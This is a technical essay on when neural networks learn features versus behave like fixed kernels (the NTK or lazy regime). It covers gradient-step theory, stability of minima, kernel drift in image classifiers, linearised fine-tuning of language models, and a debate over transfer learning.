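Two papers from 2022 made such arguments rigorous. Jimmy Ba and colleagues studied a single gradient step with n proportional to d. After a small step, the network couldn't beat the best linear function of the inputs, but after a large one it could outperform a wide range of fixed kernels on some targets. Alex Damian and colleagues studied polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions, assuming that the quadratic part depends on all r. Gradient descent needs about d²r + drᵖ samples to learn them, compared with about dᵖ for kernels. With 100 inputs, one relevant direction and degree 4, that is roughly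 10,000 samples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) work out how a large first gradient step changes the kernel. They assume that the number of samples, the width and the input dimension grow in proportion. The network takes one step on its hidden layer, then fits its output weights to fresh samples by ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty on the weights). The step moves all units along nearly the same line, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of v. The new kernel is approximately the old one applied to inputs stretched along **u**.

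The stretch grows with the step size. For the target tanh(**u**·**x**) with 10,000 each of inputs, samples and units, their formula gives a factor of 1.06 for a step size of 100 and 3.8 for a step size of 1,000. (Step sizes this large are normal under their scaling of the network.) For ReLU units, they find that the stretch mainly changes the kernel's leading components. It strengthens the one that is linear in **u**·**x** and mixes a quadratic function of **u**·**x** into the top one. Their theorem assumes a nonzero average slope and describes only the first step.

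Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, apply a similar idea to the whole of training. They replace the network with a kernel method whose inputs first pass through a trainable matrix, and reduce its training to a few differential equations. On simple polynomials, the loss curves of real shallow networks with a smooth activation function closely match the predicted ones. The equations also predict that a network needs √2 times as many steps to learn the product of two inputs as to learn the square of one, other things being equal, and experiments confirm this. On other targets, individual units specialise and the predictions get worse.

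With one input, a matrix can only stretch the whole axis, so it can't concentrate kinks where the target bends. Stretching therefore explains how a network finds the relevant directions, which all its units can share, but not how it adapts locally, which requires different units to move their kinks to different places.

### Rates for networks with weight decay

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the absolute-curvature rule to several inputs using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes. For a target g(**u**·**x**), the weight norm needed to represent it is essentially the absolute curvature of g along **u**, and adding irrelevant inputs doesn't increase it.

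Parhi and Nowak calculate how fast the error can fall for functions whose cost is below some limit, with inputs spread evenly over a ball. A network with weight decay achieves n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. No linear method can guarantee better than n^(−3/(d+3)). For d = 1, these are the 4/5 and 3/4 from before. Going by the exponents alone, halving the error takes this many times more data:

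| Inputs | Best case for a linear method | Network with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 20 billion | 3.9 |

The network in the last column has the lowest possible penalised loss. Gradient descent may not find it, because early alignment can leave a network with too few directions. The table therefore compares what the two kinds of method could achieve rather than the results of training.

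The linear method's column also describes the worst function in a class that includes some very uneven ones. Parhi and Nowak fitted two functions of two inputs with a network and with a thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method. The first function was a triangular wave along a random direction, which the network fitted well and the spline did not. The second was a sum of three Gaussian bumps, which the spline appeared, by eye, to fit as well as the network did.

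Theory also suggests that a kernel can predict well with many inputs if the target is smooth enough. Functions with d + 1 square-integrable derivatives allow a rate of n^(−(2d+2)/(3d+2)), which is never slower than n^(−2/3), and classical linear methods can reach it. A kernel can also do well if the target is close to a low-degree polynomial and there are enough samples, as with the single ReLU unit above. If the target depends only on the distance from the origin, no direction is more useful than another, so a stretch gives no advantage.

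Parhi and Nowak's results support the claim that no linearisation can match the best network on targets with corners or a few special directions. They conclude more broadly that linearisations such as the NTK do not properly capture what networks do in practice, but their results do not establish whether trained networks behave like the best one.

### Kinks that move to the wrong places

Several results from 2025 show that moving kinks can also lead to poor predictions. They concern stable minima, where the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives is at most 2/η for step size η. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if it is stable, and one might hope that stable minima also generalise well.

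Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that stability does limit the weights, but unevenly. If the loss L is half the mean squared error and no input is further than R from the origin, every stable minimum satisfies

Σ |v| ‖**w**‖ g ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

where the sum runs over all units. Without the factor g, the left side would be the cost that weight decay penalises. For each unit, g is roughly the squared share of training points on one side of the hyperplane, times their average distance from it, taking whichever side gives the smaller value. A unit that is on at only a few points has a tiny g, so it can have very large weights without making the minimum unstable.

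For inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, g falls off as (1 − t)^(d+2), where t is the distance of the hyperplane from the centre. At t = 0.9 this is 10⁻³ in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. In ten dimensions, 65% of the ball's volume lies within 0.1 of its surface, so stability hardly restrains the units where most of the data are.

With one input, predictions suffer only near the ends of the data. Liang and colleagues report that Qiao and colleagues showed in 2024 that stable minima reach the n^(−4/5) rate on any interval strictly inside the data. Over the whole range, no method can guarantee better than n^(−1/2) for the functions that stability allows, because they can bend very sharply near the ends. With d inputs, the limit is n^(−2/(d+1)), so halving the error with ten inputs takes at least 45 times as much data.

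They also tested this by training networks with 2,048 units on 512 data points. The target was a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1. With a large step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the data while its weights stayed large. They call this "neural shattering" because the hyperplanes cut the data into small pieces. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units remained active.

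The mean squared errors were about 1.105 and 0.055, respectively. The paper calls them training errors in one place, but they make sense only as errors relative to the noise-free target, since a network that has memorised noise of variance 1 has an error of about 1 against that target. The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

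A second experiment varied the number of inputs from one to five and the number of training points, n, from 32 to 512. Without weight decay, the error of the five-input networks fell only as about n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. With weight decay, and again a smaller step size, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5) in all cases.

The distribution of the inputs matters a great deal. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) prove that if all inputs lie on a sphere, a network can fit any targets perfectly, noise included, and still satisfy the stability condition. This is possible because a hyperplane can separate any single point on a sphere from the rest, so each point can have its own unit. If the targets have size 1 and each unit's weights are well balanced, the units together add only about 2.8/n to the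 largest eigenvalue, where n is the number of training points, and the output bias adds 1. With 512 points the total is at most about 1.006, well below the limit of 2.2 for a step size of 0.9.

If the data instead lie on a few flat pieces of low dimension k, the same paper proves that the gap between a stable network's errors on new and training data shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k+4)), up to logarithmic factors. For two-dimensional pieces, this guaranteed rate is n^(−1/8), which is slow but doesn't depend on the number of input variables. Such data are harder to memorise because when a unit's hyperplane passes through the middle of a piece, many training points lie on both sides of it, and stability then keeps the unit's weights small.

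## Which regime describes networks trained in practice

The networks that people use for images and language have many layers, and nobody can follow all their kinks. Researchers instead test whether such a network trains as if its hidden units were frozen. Image classifiers that start from random weights mostly do not, because their hidden units change a great deal, especially early in training. Treating the hidden units as frozen works better late in training, and sometimes when people adapt a pretrained model to a new task. But by then the network has already learned the features that stay frozen, so this is not evidence that kinks stay near their random starting positions.

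### Kinks in later layers

A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer ReLUs, which already has kinks of its own. The unit adds a kink wherever this sum crosses zero. Suppose that for a single input x the sum is

z(x) = (x)₊ − 2(x − 1)₊ − 0.5

The input to the second-layer unit rises from −0.5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1 and then falls again, so the unit is on between 0.5 and 1.5 and has a kink at each end. If the first-layer kink at 1 moves to 1.2 and the second-layer unit's own weights stay fixed, the unit's right-hand kink moves twice as far, from 1.5 to 1.9, while its left-hand kink stays at 0.5. If instead the constant term in the unit's input drops below −1, both kinks disappear. We can therefore no longer work out how fast a unit's kinks move from the ratio v/w of its own weights, because the kinks also depend on every earlier layer.

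The effect of width does carry over to deeper networks. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) estimates it for fully connected networks of fixed depth in which each layer divides its sums by √m, where m is the width. A weight between two hidden layers changes by only about 1/m, but each unit has m such weights, so their changes add up and, after the division by √m, change the unit's input by about 1/√m. Changes in the previous layer's outputs contribute a similar amount. In a very wide lazy network, the kinks of later layers therefore also stay close to where they started.

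In place of kink positions, researchers measure three things:

- the share of activation patterns that change, counting every pair of a unit and an input
- the drift of the neural tangent kernel between two moments of training
- the difference in accuracy between the network and its linearisation

Changes in activation patterns are the closest equivalent to kinks crossing data points, though they don't show which layer caused the crossing. Geiger and colleagues measure kernel drift relative to the kernel's starting size, so their measure includes changes in the kernel's overall size, which Kunin and colleagues' measure excludes.

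### Image classifiers made lazy on purpose

Chizat and colleagues tested the third of these on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. They subtracted the network's starting output, multiplied the difference by a constant between 1 and ten million, and trained for 70 epochs, or passes through the data. As the constant grew, test accuracy fell and then levelled off.

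They then tested whether wider networks would do better, using eight times as many channels in VGG-11 and seven times as many in ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The activation patterns in the linearised versions stayed the same throughout.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
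| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Freezing the features accounts for only part of the differences of 28 and 34 points. The linearised networks had enough parameters to fit the training images but fell far short of doing so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this slow progress to poor conditioning. They also cite other methods with fixed features that reached 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid the conditioning problem, that reached 77.4%. Judging by these results, freezing the features lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by something like 5 to 14 points. The true loss may be smaller, since the fixed-feature methods were trained without the usual altered copies of the images.

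Frozen features are not always worse. Geiger and colleagues trained networks of many widths m and varied a multiplier α on the output over 11 orders of magnitude. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and a smoothed ReLU, and learned to sort 10,000 images into two groups. The product α√m determined the regime at every width. The same product applies to a shallow network with an output factor of a, which becomes lazy when am is large.

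Fully connected networks with three hidden layers predicted better in the lazy regime on handwritten digits, handwritten letters, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, and the result for clothing was unclear. Feature learning also won for a fully connected network when Geiger and colleagues reduced each digit to its ten main components. (They had divided the original classes into two groups at random, so the tasks were somewhat artificial.)

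How the lazy and feature-learning regimes compare may depend on the amount of training data. Geiger and colleagues report that in a later study of a convolutional network on digits, the test error fell as n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and as n^(−1/2) with feature learning, where n is the number of training images. Halving the error would take eight times as much data in the lazy regime and four times as much with feature learning.

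These results also explain why widening a network can make it worse. If m grows while α stays fixed, α√m grows too, and the network moves from feature learning into lazy training. Where feature learning predicts better, this lowers accuracy. Width still helps in both regimes because the predictions of wider networks depend less on the random initialization. Averaging the predictions of several narrower networks gives much the same benefit.

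For smooth units in the lazy regime, the relative change in the kernel fell as 1/α, but for ReLUs it fell only as 1/√α over an intermediate range of α. Geiger and colleagues suggest that, in this range, the number of units that switch on or off at a data point, as their kinks cross it, is proportional to 1/α. If these switches change the kernel in unrelated ways, their total effect grows only as the square root of their number, which gives the 1/√α scaling. At still larger α, no unit switches at any data point, and the relative change again falls as 1/α.

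### Kernel drift during ordinary training

Networks that are not deliberately made lazy change their kernels mostly at the start of training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the kernel of ResNet-20 during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs and then more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so smaller steps late in training did not cause the slowdown.

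To test how useful the changes in the kernel were, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and continued training the linearised version. After three or four epochs of normal training, the final error was at least three times lower than with the kernel from the random start. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised version matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs. The comparison slightly favours linearisation, because they stopped the linearised runs when their test error was lowest.

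Geiger and colleagues found the same at the end of training. They froze the kernel of a trained network and used it to train a linear model from scratch, which predicted about as well as the network itself. The trained kernel therefore seems to contain most of what the network has learned, which makes its difference from the random kernel more important.

To test whether large steps caused the early departure from the linearisation, Fort and colleagues also repeated the second stage with the full network and a very low learning rate. The full network still outperformed the linearised version, but only if the second stage began within the first few epochs. Small steps alone therefore do not make a network of ordinary width lazy at the start of training.

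Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the slow phase more closely in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, using ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. After about 2,000 steps, the kernels at two different steps differed by a small but noticeable amount, and the upper limit on that difference was about the same however far apart the steps were. The distance from the kernel at a fixed step, such as step 4,000, first rose and then stayed nearly constant. The kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow region, which Zhou and colleagues call the cone effect.

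Fort and colleagues measured the kernel's constant speed over intervals of 0.4 epochs, and a kernel can move at a steady speed over such short intervals while staying within a small region. Zhou and colleagues write that the earlier study treated the kernel as approximately fixed in the later phase, but Fort and colleagues reported that it kept changing and improving. The two studies therefore disagree less than Zhou and colleagues' description suggests.

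Zhou and colleagues tested whether the remaining movement is useful by switching to linearised training at different moments. A later switch generally gave better test accuracy, even after step 2,000, and they conclude that the cone phase still has a clear advantage over fully lazy training. However, every run lasted 10,000 steps, so a later switch also meant fewer steps of linearised training. If linearised training reduces the error more slowly, as it did for Chizat and colleagues, a later switch would help for that reason too.

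The two phases do not always occur either. When Zhou and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits, its kernel kept changing throughout training.

A similar early change occurs in at least one newer architecture, the vision transformer. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel at ten training points while a vision transformer trains for 800 epochs. Most of the change came in the first 50 epochs, and pictures of the kernel looked almost identical from epoch 219 onward. But ten points are very few, and a small movement like the one in the cone phase would be hard to see in such pictures.

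The learning rate affects how much the kernel changes. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) compares networks trained from the same initial weights at different learning rates to about the same loss. Larger learning rates made the kernel match the targets more closely. The match improved mostly while the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian was falling. Theories that assume infinitely small steps may therefore underestimate feature learning in practice.

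### Linearised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a new task, often with little data. We might expect it to be lazier than training from scratch, because a small starting error favours lazy training by Chizat and colleagues' criterion, and a good pretrained model may need to change only slightly.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that it often behaves like a kernel method when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. This fits the criterion, because such a prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, which probably reduces the starting error.

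For image models, size seems to matter. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary and linearised fine-tuning of CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text. Ordinary fine-tuning always had the highest accuracy, but its lead shrank as the models grew. The paper's explanation is that larger models are more over-parametrised and so stay closer to their linearisation. A simpler explanation is that the larger models may already be close to the highest achievable accuracy, which would leave little room for any method to pull ahead.

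Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measure the distance from the linearisation directly. They point out that fine-tuning doesn't always stay in the linear regime, and to keep it there they add a penalty, with coefficient λ, on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Their bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ with it.

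They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. One task, CoLA, is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and another, SST-2, is to tell positive from negative film reviews. Here are some of their results:

| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Distance between the outputs of the two models | Accuracy |
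|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The title of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' paper claims more than the CoLA and SST-2 results support. They conclude that a stronger penalty brings the fine-tuned model closer to its linearisation with little loss of accuracy. This is roughly right for CoLA up to λ = 10. For SST-2, a penalty of 1 made the weights move only a fifth as far, but the outputs ended up further from the linearised model's than without any penalty. The accuracies are also those of the fine-tuned model, so they don't measure how well the linearised one would have done.

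Some recent theory agrees with the experiments. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when one fine-tunes a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer. But *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that pretrained weights can shift fine-tuning towards either regime in a much simpler model, a linear network in which each input has its own chain of weights. In that model, lazy fine-tuning finds the solution with the smallest squared weights and rich fine-tuning finds a sparse one, a difference much like that between the squared and absolute penalties on curvature in shallow ReLU networks.

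Kernel analyses can also make fine-tuning look simpler than it is. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) computes a kernel from the last hidden layer of the language model LLaMA 3-8B before any fine-tuning. It concludes that fine-tuning through a single position in the text has fewer than six effective degrees of freedom, calculated as the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. With 500 texts, however, 176 to 199 eigenvalues were needed to account for 95% of the sum, so many smaller components could still matter. The argument also assumes that the gradients don't change during fine-tuning.

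Lazy fine-tuning is useful in task arithmetic, where people fine-tune a model separately on several tasks and add up the weight changes to combine the skills. The effects of these changes on the output can interfere in an ordinary network, but they add up exactly in a linearised model. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes linearisation as central to this line of work and cites earlier studies that connect it to more reliable model editing.

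### The dispute over transfer between tasks

A much-discussed forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, argues that even if a frozen kernel predicts well on some tasks, it matters that the hidden units don't learn anything, because transfer learning depends on what they learn. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related model of wide networks.) People routinely train a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another for which they have less data. This works because the hidden units have learned to respond to useful things such as curves or grammar. In the infinite-width kernel limit, the hidden units don't change, so a unit that detects cars would have to exist by chance at the start.

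One commenter replied that a useful feature could be a combination of many units that each change very little, rather than a single unit. The commenter also noted that training on the first task moves the starting point for the second, which affects the solution when many solutions fit the data. The post's author partly accepted both points and settled on the weaker claim that the kernel limit allows only the minimal amount of transfer.

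A short calculation shows how little that is. Let g be the function after the first task and y the target of the second. Training with a fixed kernel on the new data removes part of the difference between them and leaves an error of

(1 − P)(y − g)

where P is a linear operation that depends only on the kernel, the new inputs and the training time. If y equals g, the error is zero. If y equals −g, the error is twice as large as it would be from a start at zero, and the squared error four times as large. But a network that had learned good features for g could use them just as well for −g, since it would only have to reverse its output weights. With a fixed kernel, the first task helps only if its answers resemble those of the second.

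The commenter's strongest argument was that kernels seemed to predict as well as real networks, which would be surprising if learning features were essential. The author answered with a study that compared standard-width networks with kernel regression using each network's kernel at initialization. The kernel's accuracy was 0.5% lower on handwritten digits, 13% lower on CIFAR and 18% lower on part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Widening the networks narrowed the gap. The commenter then moved "moderately" towards the author's view.

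They also discussed a study that seemed to show transfer with a kernel. The kernel came from a network that ordinary training had already changed, so its features were not random. Similarly, lazy fine-tuning can transfer well because pretraining supplied the features. The theory that the post criticises includes no such earlier training.

St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the kernel limit. They point out that many small changes can add up, and they object to the best-known demonstration that the limit learns no features. In that demonstration, Yang and Hu trained networks to represent words and tested them on analogies, and the kernel limit scored close to zero. St-Arnaud and colleagues attribute this to the network having only one hidden layer. Each word had its own separate input, so different words had unrelated random representations. With two hidden layers and ReLUs, the representations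 are correlated from the start.

This is true but doesn't help much, because by the formula they use, every pair of different words starts with the same correlation, 1/π, or about 0.32. Training still has to supply the information about which words are similar.

They prove that training changes the similarity between two representations, measured by their inner product, but their theorem doesn't give the size of the change. Under the scaling for wide networks, the change is of order 1, far smaller than the random differences between pairs at the start, which are of order √m. Subtracting the starting representation could in principle recover what training added, as the forum commenter suspected. But the network's own kernel doesn't perform this subtraction, so a later task gains almost nothing from the change.

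Their experiment is also hard to reconcile with the lazy limit. They trained networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

| Width | Movement of the whole layer | Largest movement of one unit | Typical movement of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| 30,000 | 10.6 | 0.138 | 0.061 |

The last column is the first divided by the square root of the width. In the lazy limit, the movement of the whole layer should level off and the movement of single units should shrink, but both grew. These networks either had not reached the limit or trained under conditions that differed between the two widths, so the numbers are weak evidence about features in the limit itself.

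A better reason to keep the NTK is that it can approximate some architectures well. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a large comparison from 2020 in which kernels often beat finite-width networks, though ordinary convolutional networks usually beat the kernels. These results agree with those of Geiger and colleagues for fully connected and convolutional networks. The kernel is also a useful baseline for networks too large to train, because its predictions have an exact formula.

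St-Arnaud and colleagues also address a separate problem with depth. As an infinitely wide network gets deeper, its kernel distinguishes less and less between different inputs, and the kernel's predictions away from the training data become the same everywhere. They prove that the predictions stay well behaved if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the number of training points. The kernel still remains fixed during training, so this result makes it usable for deeper networks but does not improve transfer.
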